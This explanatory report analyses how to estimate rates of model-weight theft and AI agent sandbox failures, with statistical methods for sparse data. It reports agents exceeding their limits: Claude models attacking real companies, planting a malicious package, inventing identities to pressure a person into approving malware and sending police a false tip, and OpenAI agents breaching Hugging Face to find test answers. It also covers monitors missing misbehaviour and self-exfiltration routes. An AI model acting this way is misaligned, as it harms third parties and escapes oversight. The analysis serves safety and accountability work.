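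Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that Google researchers developed an earlier form of distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Companies now use distillation widely to create training data. Toner said that researchers who distil a commercial model are largely seen as acting legitimately, as long as they do not build a competitor to it.

US companies accuse Chinese ones of doing this. AFP's *US AI giants accuse Chinese rivals of mass data theft* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had extracted abilities from Claude through 16 million exchanges. In July a White House official said the government had evidence that Moonshot had built its Kimi K3 model with improper access to US models. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, by Shepard and Eastland, notes that China has rejected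 such claims and that the practice violates the US companies' terms of service.

Even if every allegation in the February accusation is true, no weights were stolen, though someone tallying thefts from headlines could count three stolen models. Distillation also requires a different measure of exposure, such as accounts or queries, and different defences, such as closing suspicious accounts partway through a campaign.

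### Is any theft of closed frontier weights known?

No confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights appears to be public as of the end of November 2026. A closed model is one whose weights the developer does not publish. The closest thing to a contrary statement is in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report from about the start of October, where Alper wrote that only a few cases of malicious actors stealing model weights are known. The leaks described above would fit that wording, so it does not imply that weights were stolen from a closed frontier developer.

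Alper wrote about letters in which Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) for data on every known attempt to gain illegal access to their weights. Data on attempts would be valuable to forecasters because ten serious attempts that all failed would be much stronger evidence about a company's defences than a decade in which nobody tried. Forecasters currently cannot tell from the public record which of these has happened.

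Anthropic has also had a legal reason to disclose a theft. A company that sells shares to the public must tell investors about events that matter to its business, and the theft of its best model would surely qualify. Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share sale, on 26 October. Its warnings, as summarised in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, cover hackers working for governments, people who might take a job under a false identity, and employees who might come under pressure to share secrets. These warnings describe what could happen, so they are compatible with no theft or with one that the company has not discovered.

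The same filing disclosed that Anthropic delayed training a new frontier model to strengthen its protection against weight theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported that the delay lasted more than a month. A company preparing to sell shares is unlikely to delay its main product without good reason, so this precaution is more informative than the filing's warnings. It suggests that Anthropic considered its existing protection too weak for that model, but it is not evidence that anyone breached that protection.

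### Self-exfiltration

There is no publicly confirmed case of self-exfiltration either, although many agents got past the limits of their sandboxes in 2026. Part of the reason is that developers typically run the model on one set of servers, from which it sends commands to a sandbox on another. An agent that breaks out of the sandbox can reach neighboring systems, but these may not include the servers that hold the weights. It would then have to find a route to those servers and move what may be terabytes of data without setting off an alarm. Moving one terabyte takes more than two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second.

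As far as investigators could tell, the agents were also looking for something other than model weights. ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were searching for the solutions to their test, and that Hugging Face warned the breach had exposed internal datasets and user credentials. The closest case on record to agents stealing weights is probably the incident of 19 July, when agents spread through OpenAI's own systems.

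The absence of self-exfiltration cases across a large number of agent runs is weaker evidence of a low failure rate than it seems, because most runs probably gave the agent no route to its weights. Developers do not publish how many runs did provide a route.

### How many developer-years of exposure

Exposure to theft by people can be roughly counted, because few companies hold closed frontier weights and the release dates of their models are public. The table counts each company's exposure through the end of November 2026 under two rules. The looser rule starts counting from a company's first closed model that was close to the best of its time, and the stricter rule from its first closed GPT-4-class model, when the weights had become a more obvious target.

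| Company | Looser start | Years | Stricter start | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3, June 2020 | 6.5 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.7 |
| Google | PaLM, April 2022 | 4.7 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 3.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude, March 2023 | 3.7 | Claude 3, March 2024 | 2.7 |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Grok 3, February 2025 | 1.8 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 1.8 |
| Meta | January 2026 at the earliest | 0.9 | January 2026 at the earliest | 0.9 |
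| Total | | 17.6 | | 12.1 |

Meta's entry in the table starts late because the company published the weights of the Llama models it released up to 2025, so there were no secret weights to steal. The table omits Moonshot because it also publishes its weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

The choice of companies matters about as much as the choice of dates. The senators sent their letter to nine companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). Counting these four from their founding or from their first large model of their own adds about 7.5 years, for a total of roughly 25. But probably not all four have a model that matches the frontier. Including Chinese developers with closed models would add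 more years, though outsiders know little about what those companies may have lost.

Counting from release dates also understates the exposure, because a developer holds the finished weights for some time before it releases a model. Adding six months for each of the five companies in the table would raise the total by 2.5 years. None of these adjustments takes the total much beyond 30 years, so the exposure is small under any reasonable way of counting.

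A developer-year is a crude unit because a company with 20 people who can copy the weights counts the same as one with 2,000. The senators asked each company how many Chinese nationals it employs and how many of them have direct or indirect privileged access to weights. If companies published the total number of people with such access, whatever their nationality, forecasters could count person-years of access and compare developers more fairly.

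### From several failures to none

The number of failures depends heavily on how narrowly the class is defined. In the table below, "in-house" means only the developer and the providers hosting its models hold the weights. The definition has to include hosting providers because OpenAI and Anthropic run their models partly in cloud companies' data centres.

| Reference class | Cases | Failures | Exposure |
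|---|---|---|---|
| Any restricted weights | NovelAI, LLaMA, Mistral, possibly Fireworks AI | 3 or 4 | Unknown |
| Restricted weights of frontier models | LLaMA, arguably Mistral | 1 or 2 | Unknown |
| Restricted weights held in-house | NovelAI, possibly Fireworks AI | 1 or 2 | Unknown |
| Closed frontier weights held in-house | None | 0 | About 12 to 18 developer-years |

The count is zero because no case involved weights that were both at or near the frontier and unshared by their owner. LLaMA and the Mistral model were at or near the frontier, but their owners had shared the weights, while NovelAI's unshared weights were far from the frontier.

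Anyone can get a base rate of zero by adding conditions that exclude every known failure, so each condition needs a justification that does not depend on the result. There is a good reason to exclude shared weights, because a developer that sends out copies adds holders it cannot supervise. Both LLaMA and the Mistral model leaked after their owners had shared them. A company that has never shared its weights can reasonably leave out those two cases, but one that plans to share them with customers should base its estimate mainly on them.

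The case for excluding models below the frontier is weaker. Large developers can spend far more on security than NovelAI could, which suggests a lower rate of theft, but their models are also worth far more to thieves and attract governments as well as hobbyists, which suggests a higher one. It is hard to know which effect is larger, so NovelAI's breach is still some evidence that outsiders can take weights from a company trying to keep them private, even if the theft rate for companies like it would not carry over to OpenAI or Google.

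It would also be a mistake to divide the LLaMA and Mistral leaks by the 17.6 developer-years in the earlier table. The result, about 11% per developer per year, wouldn't apply to any developer, because neither leak happened in the class those developer-years were counted for. Calculating a rate for these leaks would require a different denominator, such as the number of gated releases or of outside holders, and nobody appears to have counted either.

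Counting leaks per calendar year avoids the problem of the missing denominators. Three leaks between October 2022 and November 2026 come to about 0.7 a year. Starting the count at the first leak inflates this rate because it leaves out the quiet period before it. Starting in June 2020 lowers the rate to just under 0.5 a year. Both figures are for the whole industry, so a forecaster could use either to predict whether some restricted model will leak next year, but not to estimate the chance that a particular company will lose its weights.

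## Failures that were found late or missed

The counts of sandbox failures and lost weights include only cases that somebody noticed and made public. Anthropic's searches of its own transcripts, the logs of what its models wrote and did in each run, are the best evidence so far of how many cases such counts can leave out. In August, the company found a case it had missed in July.

### Four incidents in seven runs

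Anthropic now reports four incidents, one more than it disclosed in July. In each, Claude was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Irregular built the environments for all four, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, and a misconfiguration left each connected to the internet. Anthropic published its fullest account on 9 September 2026.

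| Model | Runs | What Claude reached | What ended the run | When Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | A third party's machine, with administrator access, and one person's data | The token budget ran out | August |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | The company's system stopped responding, in the run Anthropic studied most closely | 24 July |
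| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | A public software registry, then a security vendor's database | The session timed out | 24 July |
| Internal research model | 1 | One company's application, after a scan of roughly 9,000 targets | The model concluded that the target was real and stopped | 24 July |

The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and nothing in Anthropic's accounts suggests that a person noticed any of them at the time. The software registry removed Mythos 5's malicious package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. By the end of July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected in the first three incidents, and neither had detected the activity. The internal model may have stopped by chance, because it usually continued the attack when Anthropic replayed that part of the run.

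Anthropic has also withdrawn part of its July explanation, which said that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. After further tests, it concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence that the systems were real. Mythos 5 had also reached the internet with credentials it found during the exercise, so its case is closer to the line between using an open path and escaping. The incident count is unchanged, but forecasters who assume that better configuration checks would solve the whole problem are relying on the earlier account.

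### A quick search, a missed batch and a wide search

Anthropic began its first review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and found three incidents within a day. To search so many transcripts quickly, it relied on AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across this set in August while gathering material for METR's independent investigation, and found the fourth incident in it before METR's reviewers started work.

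Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. It then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that showed such signs. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

Anthropic had found all four cases before its wide search, although the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* implies that it needed that search to find them. The wide search is useful as a check on the earlier searches, but it added no failures to the count.

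### Which transcripts were real exposure

Depending on which transcripts go into the denominator, the failure rate varies by a factor of nearly 3,000.

| Runs that went wrong | Transcripts searched | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 141,006 hacking tests in which internet access was possible | 1 in 23,500 |
| 7 | 9.2 million with signs of internet access | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 7 | 481 million of many kinds | 1 in 69 million |

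Anthropic has not published the size of the missed batch, so the combined failure rate for the hacking tests can't be calculated exactly once the seventh failure is included. The missing figure matters little, because the rate would be about one in 21,600 if the batch held 10,000 transcripts and about one in 34,400 if it held 100,000.

It matters much more whether a transcript records a run in which the failure could really have happened. A run in a properly sealed sandbox doesn't count as exposure to open paths, because there are none for the agent to find, but it does count as exposure to sandbox escapes, because the agent could have tried to break the seal.

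Most of the 481 million transcripts probably offered little chance of either. They include training runs, many tests unrelated to hacking, and the logs of subagents (helper agents that a main agent starts). One task can therefore appear as several transcripts. The 9.2 million flagged transcripts are also a poor measure of access, since an agent can mention a web address without being able to visit it.

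The 141,006 hacking tests are the closest measure of real exposure, but they may still overcount it. Claude could have obtained internet access in all of them, but Anthropic has not disclosed how many used a misconfigured environment. If 2,000 did, six failures would be a rate of about one in 330 for such environments. If most of the 141,006 runs were short, the average rate also understates the risk of a run as long as 30 hours.

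Forecasters can use each rate as long as they multiply it by the kind of exposure it was calculated from. Applying the rate of one in 69 million to 141,006 hacking tests would give an expected 0.002 failures, but six occurred.

### How severe a failure has to be

Anthropic's wide search ruled out only further cases "of similar or worse severity". A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, in which Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed a fee or access token to reach data, or used link shorteners to get around limits on its web tool. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the server belonged to a university and that Anthropic's review was continuing.

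In most of these cases, the agents misused web access they had been given. Getting around the web tool's limits is closer to a containment failure. Anthropic considers all of these cases much less serious than the four incidents, which seems fair, but a developer that counts every breach of a limit would count more failures than one that counts only break-ins.

A developer's search of its own records can also miss what its models do on other people's machines. While the UK AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5 in the summer, the model invented identities to pressure a real person into approving malware, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The institute reported the case, and Anthropic left it out of its September assessment to study it separately. Either the wide search did not cover the institute's transcripts or Anthropic judged the case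 less severe.

### Correcting for detection

If failures occur at a true rate *p* per run and each is detected with probability *d*, the observed rate is *p* × *d*. Dividing the observed rate by *d* therefore gives the true rate. If Anthropic's July review had found only half of the failures in the runs it covered, the six it found would imply a total of about twelve, or one in 11,750 runs.

The correction also applies when nobody has observed a failure. If detection is perfect, *n* independent runs without an observed failure put the 95% upper bound on *p* at about 3/*n*. If detection is imperfect, that bound applies only to the rate of detected failures, *p* × *d*, so the upper bound on *p* is about 3/(*nd*).

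| Detection probability | Upper bound after 100,000 runs with no observed failure |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 per 100,000 |
| 50% | 6 per 100,000 |
| 10% | 30 per 100,000 |
| 1% | 300 per 100,000 |

Runs with no detected failures are weaker evidence of a low failure rate when detection is imperfect. A developer that detects no failures in 100,000 runs, with a 10% chance of noticing each one, has as much evidence as a developer that detects none in 10,000 runs with perfect detection. If neither the number of runs nor the chance of detection is public, outsiders cannot calculate a bound on the failure rate. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had produced no evidence of agents hacking third parties. That is mildly reassuring, but METR gave neither the number of runs nor an estimate of how many such cases its scan would have caught.

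Using an average value of *d* can make the bound too optimistic. Suppose a forecaster thinks *d* is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. The average of 50% gives a bound of 6/*n*. But a clean record is much more likely if the search is bad. A calculation that includes both possible values gives a bound of about 23/*n*, almost four times as high.

#### Estimating *d*

A search can miss a failure because nobody examines the transcript, or because the reviewer examines it and sees nothing wrong. The probability of detection is therefore the chance that the transcript is examined multiplied by the chance that the reviewer then recognizes the failure. In July, Anthropic missed the fourth incident because it was in transcripts that its agents had not searched, so better instructions for judging a transcript would not have helped.

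One way to measure *d* is to plant known failures among the transcripts and count how many the search finds. Anthropic's wide search provided a somewhat similar test, since the company already knew about four incidents and the search found all of them. This is weak evidence, because a search that catches only 47% of failures would find all four about 5% of the time. The four may also have been unusually easy to find, since Anthropic designed the search after studying them.

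Anthropic's tests of its monitors show that *d* can vary greatly between failures. Its offline monitor, an AI system that reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to treat the activity as allowed. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. This monitor was therefore most likely to miss the incident that worried Anthropic most. Anthropic reports that its newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catch such behaviour.

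The detection probability *d* is also likely to change over time. If a developer improves its monitoring, it may record more failures than in the previous year even though fewer occurred. Anyone comparing the two years needs an estimate of *d* for each.

### Estimating the total from two searches

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them and releasing them. They then make a second catch and check how many of the marked fish are in it. If half of the marked fish turn up again, the second catch probably contains about half of all the fish. This method, capture-recapture, also works for failures that two searches have found. If one search finds *a* failures, another finds *b*, and *m* of them appear in both, the estimated total is

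*N* ≈ (*a* × *b*) / *m*.

Anthropic found three incidents in the July review and four in the wide search, with three in common. The estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which suggests that none are missing. This equals the wide search's own count because that search found every incident from the July review.

With so few incidents, missing one more would have changed the estimate substantially. If the wide search had recovered only two of the three July incidents and still found four in total, the estimate would have been six. A mediocre search could also have recovered all three by chance. One that finds only 37% of failures would do so about 5% of the time, and at that detection rate, the four incidents it found would imply about eleven in total.

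The formula also assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that a failure found in one is no more likely than other failures to be found in the second. Anthropic's searches were not independent, because both looked for signs that Claude had reached the internet, both used AI to read transcripts, and Anthropic knew about the four incidents before it began the wide search. An agent that got into one of the company's internal systems without using the internet might have left no public address, and the first stage could have discarded its transcript.

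Suppose 20 failures occurred, ten conspicuous and ten that left few traces, and each of two searches finds 90% of the conspicuous ones and 10% of the others. Each search is then expected to find ten failures, with about 8.2 in common, and the formula gives a total of about 12. This estimate is about eight too low because both searches tend to miss the same failures. When searches share blind spots in this way, the result is better read as a minimum.

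### Searches by outsiders

A second search for failures finds more if it uses different evidence from the first. Network logs can show connections that are missing from an agent's transcript, and the organisations the agent connected to have their own records.

Outsiders have begun to look for traces of OpenAI's agents in this way. The Next Web reports that researchers identified at least ten sites the agents had used without OpenAI disclosing it. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations, most of which it has not named. If OpenAI's list is rounded to 100 and each of the ten sites belongs to a different organisation, capture-recapture gives a total of about 125 affected organisations if eight of the ten are on the list, and 500 if only two are. OpenAI could do this comparison without naming anybody, and the result would be more informative than either list alone.

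The comparison fails if nobody can tell whose agents left the traces. In late September the research lab Transluce told the Canadian government about apparent attempts on 28 May and 9 June to hack the website of the country's national library and archives. The attempts seem to have failed. They resembled other activity that Transluce had attributed to OpenAI's agents, but the lab could not confidently link them to the company.

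METR may provide a more independent search of Anthropic's records. Under the agreement that Anthropic described in September, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The initial term was eight weeks, compared with six days on site for METR's study of OpenAI's agents. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by the end of November 2026. It published a report on Anthropic that month, but this was a separate project, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

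The separate project shows one limit of such access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. If similar terms govern the incident investigation, readers may learn how many failures METR found but not how many runs it examined.

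### Delays make recent months look safer

Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident, more than twice the longest delay among the first three. Milder cases can also take a long time to find. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages, and on 18 July the model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic found the case 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

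Such delays distort comparisons over time, because recent failures have had less time to come to light. Suppose 100 failures occur every quarter, and people find half of those still undiscovered every three months. At the end of a quarter, they will have found about 28 of that quarter's failures and about 95 from the same quarter a year earlier. The record would show a fall of roughly 70% although the failure rate had not changed. A forecaster can correct for this by dividing each quarter's count by the share of failures that people would normally have found by now, or by leaving out the latest months.

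The detection delays in the public record are probably too short to use for this correction without adjustment. A failure that nobody has found has no recorded delay, so the longest delays are missing from the average.

The fault behind an incident can go unnoticed for even longer than the incident itself. Opus 4.6 got online in January by the same route that the internal research model later used. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew of the misconfiguration until the July review, so at least one route to the internet stayed open for months while tests continued. There are few separate faults, but each can leave many runs exposed before anyone fixes it.

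### Stolen weights leave nothing missing

Stealing a copy of model weights leaves the original files in place and doesn't disrupt the developer's service or add to its bills. Other kinds of theft tend to be easier to notice. In March 2026, for example, attackers stole an access key from METR and spent a substantial amount of its credits on public AI models, which is the kind of loss that shows up in an account balance.

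A developer that doesn't notice its weights being copied may not find out until a copy appears somewhere. The public learned of the LLaMA and Mistral leaks because somebody spread the files, and their circulation is also the main evidence that NovelAI lost its weights. A criminal group or a government that wanted to use a model privately would have good reason to keep the files to itself.

The chance of detecting a theft of weights is therefore close to 100% if the thief posts them publicly, but it could be very low if the thief keeps them secret. The clean record of closed frontier weights is good evidence against public leaks but much weaker evidence against quiet thefts. If only a quarter of quiet thefts were ever detected, the 17.6 developer-years under the looser rule would count as about 4.4.

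Security firms publish figures on how long intruders typically stay in a network before anyone notices them. These figures cover only intrusions that were eventually discovered, so they are a poor guide to thefts that may never be discovered. They also measure how long the victim takes to notice an intrusion, which can be much shorter than the time before it becomes public. The intrusion into OpenAI's forum, for example, took more than a year to become public.

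### Reasons to stay silent, and duties to report

A company that discovers its model weights have been stolen may prefer to keep quiet. Disclosure could worry customers, attract lawsuits and show other attackers where to look, and the theft is unlikely to become public unless the thief or an employee talks. Developers are somewhat less likely to stay silent about sandbox failures. If an agent breaks into another company, that company may find out and complain, and the developer can gain trust by speaking first. When weights are stolen, the developer is often the only direct victim. Anthropic disclosed its sandbox incidents even though the victims it had reached knew nothing about them.

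Reporting laws are meant to change these incentives. California's SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. But a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so the developer may never have to report one that causes no visible harm. Anthropic's four incidents would probably fall outside the law too, since nobody is reported to have been hurt. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. The accompanying code of practice is broader than SB 53 because it lists the exfiltration of weights as a serious incident, and it calls for signatories to submit a first report within five days of learning of one.

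These deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, as The Next Web points out, and learning of one can be expensive. OpenAI's proposal that Congress require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls appears to have the same limit. Such laws make developers more likely to disclose the failures they find but do little to make them more likely to find failures. They could also discourage developers from looking, since developers only have to report what they know about. Requiring developers to keep logs and search them at set intervals would address this directly.

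## Calculating a rate from few failures or none

When there have been many failures, dividing their number by the exposure gives a good estimate of the failure rate. When there have been none, as with the theft of closed frontier weights, this gives zero, and few people believe that a developer's chance of losing its weights is exactly zero. Statisticians have several methods for small counts. Two standard ones start from different assumptions, and their estimates differ by less than 5% after ten failures, but one is twice the other after none.

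### The rule of three

If runs are independent and each has the same chance *p* of failure, the probability of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If a 5% chance counts as surprising, the highest believable value of *p* solves

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after 1,000 runs without a failure is about 3 in 1,000. The 3 comes from the choice of 95% confidence, and for 99% it becomes 4.6.

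Testers also use the rule in reverse, to decide how many trials they need. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, designed tests for software that judges whether shoppers are old enough to buy restricted goods. For 95% confidence that the software fails on fewer than 5%, 0.5% or 0.2% of underage shoppers, the exact formula requires 58.4, 597.6 or 1,496.3 trials without a failure. They rounded these to 60, 600 and 1,500, the numbers the rule of three gives. They also left out very young children, because the software would almost certainly classify them correctly, which would make it look more reliable than it was. Counting sandbox runs that offered no real chance of failure likewise makes the sandbox look more reliable than it is.

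Weights can be stolen at any time, so exposure is measured in developer-years. If thefts occur independently at a constant rate *λ* per developer-year, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of none in *t* developer-years is e<sup>−*λt*</sup>. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper bound of *λ* ≈ 3/*t*.

If the true failure rate were above one of these bounds, a record with no failures would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The probability that the true rate is below the bound also depends on which rates seemed plausible beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95%. The bound is also not a best guess at the true rate.

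### The rule of succession and the Jeffreys estimate

A best guess at the failure rate requires a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible rates before anyone looks at the record. Bayes' theorem then gives more weight to the rates that make the record more probable, and the resulting distribution is called the posterior.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used a flat prior, which treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *x* failures in *n* runs, the chance that the next run fails is then

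(*x* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The rule of succession gives an estimated failure rate of one in 1,002 after 1,000 clean runs. It assumes a flat prior, which implies a 50% chance that the sandbox fails in more than half of its runs, and nobody who installs a sandbox believes that. The choice of prior hardly matters after thousands of runs, but it strongly affects the estimate when there are only a few.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, applied the rule to a method of building software instead of the software itself. If a method has succeeded in all *n* past uses, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A team that has built ten sealed test environments without a mistake would therefore have a 1 in 12 chance of making one in the eleventh, even if agents had completed a million runs in the first ten. Littlewood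 and Strigini considered even this kind of estimate optimistic, because a new project is rarely similar enough to the old ones.

The British statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a different prior, proportional to 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which gives

(*x* + ½) / (*n* + 1).

Before any runs, the Jeffreys prior gives a 6% chance that the failure rate is below 1%, compared with 1% under the flat prior. After 1,000 clean runs, its estimate is one in 2,002, about half of Laplace's. Its advantage is that it gives the same answer whether failure is expressed as a chance or as odds. A prior that is flat for the chance of failure is not flat for the odds, so two people who both claim to know nothing can get different answers because they chose different scales. The Jeffreys prior's consistency is a mathematical property and provides no evidence about sandboxes.

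For rates over time, the usual prior is a gamma distribution with two parameters, *a* and *b*. It works roughly as if the forecaster had already seen *a* failures in *b* years. After *x* real failures in *t* years, the estimated rate is

(*a* + *x*) / (*b* + *t*),

and the probability of no failure in the next *s* years is

((*b* + *t*) / (*b* + *t* + *s*))<sup>*a* + *x*</sup>.

A flat prior corresponds to *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and the Jeffreys prior to *a* = ½ and *b* = 0.

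### Fifteen developer-years without a known theft

Depending on the starting dates, five companies have held closed frontier weights for about 12 to 18 developer-years without a known theft. Taking 15 as a middle value, and assuming that the same five developers operate for one more year, the coming exposure is five developer-years. The chance of at least one theft in that year is

- **Jeffreys prior:** 1 − (15/20)<sup>½</sup> ≈ 13%
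- **Flat prior:** 1 − 15/20 = 25%
- **Rate at its 95% upper bound of 3/15:** 1 − e<sup>−5 × 0.2</sup> ≈ 63%

The last figure assumes the highest rate reasonably consistent with the record. It is useful for planning against a bad case, but quoting it as the chance of a theft would be misleading.

We cannot use the record to decide which prior is right, because both calculations already include all of it and differ only in the prior. More years without a theft would not help. The estimated rate is 0.5/*t* under the Jeffreys prior and 1/*t* under the flat prior, so the second is twice the first whether *t* is 15 or 1,500. Individual rates are also hard to tell apart. The chance of seeing no thefts in 15 developer-years is 61% if the rate is one theft in 30 developer-years, and 37% if it is one in 15.

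A prior with *a* and *b* close to zero adds almost nothing to the data, as if the forecaster had seen no failures in no time. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this prior works reasonably well when there are failures to learn from, but not when there are none. In that case the posterior is not a valid probability distribution, so it yields no forecast.

A forecaster with other evidence can use an informed prior. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) shows that the gamma estimate is a weighted average of the prior rate and the observed rate, with the prior counting as *b* years of observation. Suppose an expert believes that the rate is about 2% per developer-year, and trusts this as much as 25 developer-years of data. Then *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 25, and the chance of a theft next year falls to about 6%. Most of the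 reduction comes from the 25 assumed developer-years, so the expert should be able to explain why the prior deserves that much weight.

Changing how exposure is counted has a smaller effect. With 12.1 developer-years, the chance is 16% under the Jeffreys prior and 29% under the flat prior. With 17.6 developer-years, it is 12% under the Jeffreys prior and 22% under the flat prior.

Undetected thefts matter more. If only a quarter of thefts ever come to light, the 15 developer-years count as 3.75, and the chance of at least one theft next year is 35% under the Jeffreys prior and 57% under the flat one. The chance of a theft that eventually comes to light is still 13% or 25%. Forecasters therefore have to specify whether they mean any theft or only one that comes to light.

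### What the first failure changes

Suppose a developer now discovers that somebody copied its weights during one of those 15 developer-years. The exposure stays the same, but the failure count rises from zero to one.

| Method | Rate with no theft | Chance next year | Rate with one theft | Chance next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys prior | 1 in 30 | 13% | 1 in 10 | 35% |
| Flat prior | 1 in 15 | 25% | 1 in 7.5 | 44% |
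| 95% upper bound | 1 in 5 | 63% | 1 in 3.2 | 79% |

After one theft, the Jeffreys estimate of the rate triples and the flat one doubles. Any method that gives a low rate after a short clean record has to revise it sharply when a failure appears, so a large jump does not show that the earlier estimate was careless. The upper bound rises from 3/*t* to 4.7/*t*, so the developers would need about 24 developer-years with one theft to get the same bound as 15 developer-years with none.

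The choice of prior matters less as failures accumulate. After ten failures, the estimates from the Jeffreys prior and the flat prior differ by less than 5%. Anthropic's first review found six failed runs among 141,006 hacking tests. The rate is one in 23,500 by simple division, one in 21,700 with the Jeffreys prior and one in 20,100 with the flat prior. Whether the six failures were separate matters much more than which of these estimates is used.

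### Failures that share a cause

All of these formulas assume that failures are independent. When runs share a fault, a large number of them can provide much less evidence than it seems. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people from one household, whose answers tend to be alike. They calculate an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative:

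effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

Here *m* is the number of runs in each group, and *ρ* measures how similar the outcomes within a group are, from 0 if the runs are independent to 1 if they always fail or succeed together. The table applies the formula to 100,000 clean runs, divided equally among 100 sandbox configurations.

| Similarity within a configuration (*ρ*) | Effective number of runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
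|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0.003% |
| 0.01 | 9,100 | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 990 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

The formula was designed for averages, so the middle rows are approximate. The last row is easy to check, because if all the runs in a configuration succeed or fail together, the developer has effectively run only 100 tests.

Forecasters can't measure *ρ* from a record with no failures, because it has no failures that could cluster. They have to judge it from how the system works, such as whether all the sandboxes use one package server or one configuration template. When there have been failures, grouping them by cause can greatly widen the uncertainty. With six independent failures, the top of the usual 95% interval for the rate is about six times the bottom. If all six share a cause and count as one failure, the top is about 220 times the bottom.

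In the theft example, common causes leave the industry-wide forecast unchanged but raise the risk to each developer. Suppose the 15 developer-years came from five developers over three years, and that anything that exposes one developer's weights exposes everyone's. The record then counts as only three independent years, and next year counts as one instead of five. Under the flat prior, the chance of at least one theft next year is 1/(3 + 1), which is still 25%. But the chance for a single developer, which an insurer would care about, rises from 6% to 25% because any theft now affects all five.

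#### Multiplying the failure rates of several barriers

The assumption of independence is especially tempting when a system has several layers of protection. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed a car that drives itself in traffic jams. In its simplified example, three sensors look for pedestrians and the car brakes if at least two detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians. The rule of succession gives them failure rates of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If their failures are independent, the combined system misses about one pedestrian in 90,000. Testing the whole system would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, so the assumption of independence takes the place of 99% of the data that would otherwise be needed.

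Independent failure is plausible for a camera, a radar and a laser scanner, though fog or an unusual obstacle might affect more than one. It is much less plausible for software. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of one program, then ran them on a million test cases. Butler and Finelli report in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the versions failed on the same cases far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same ones.

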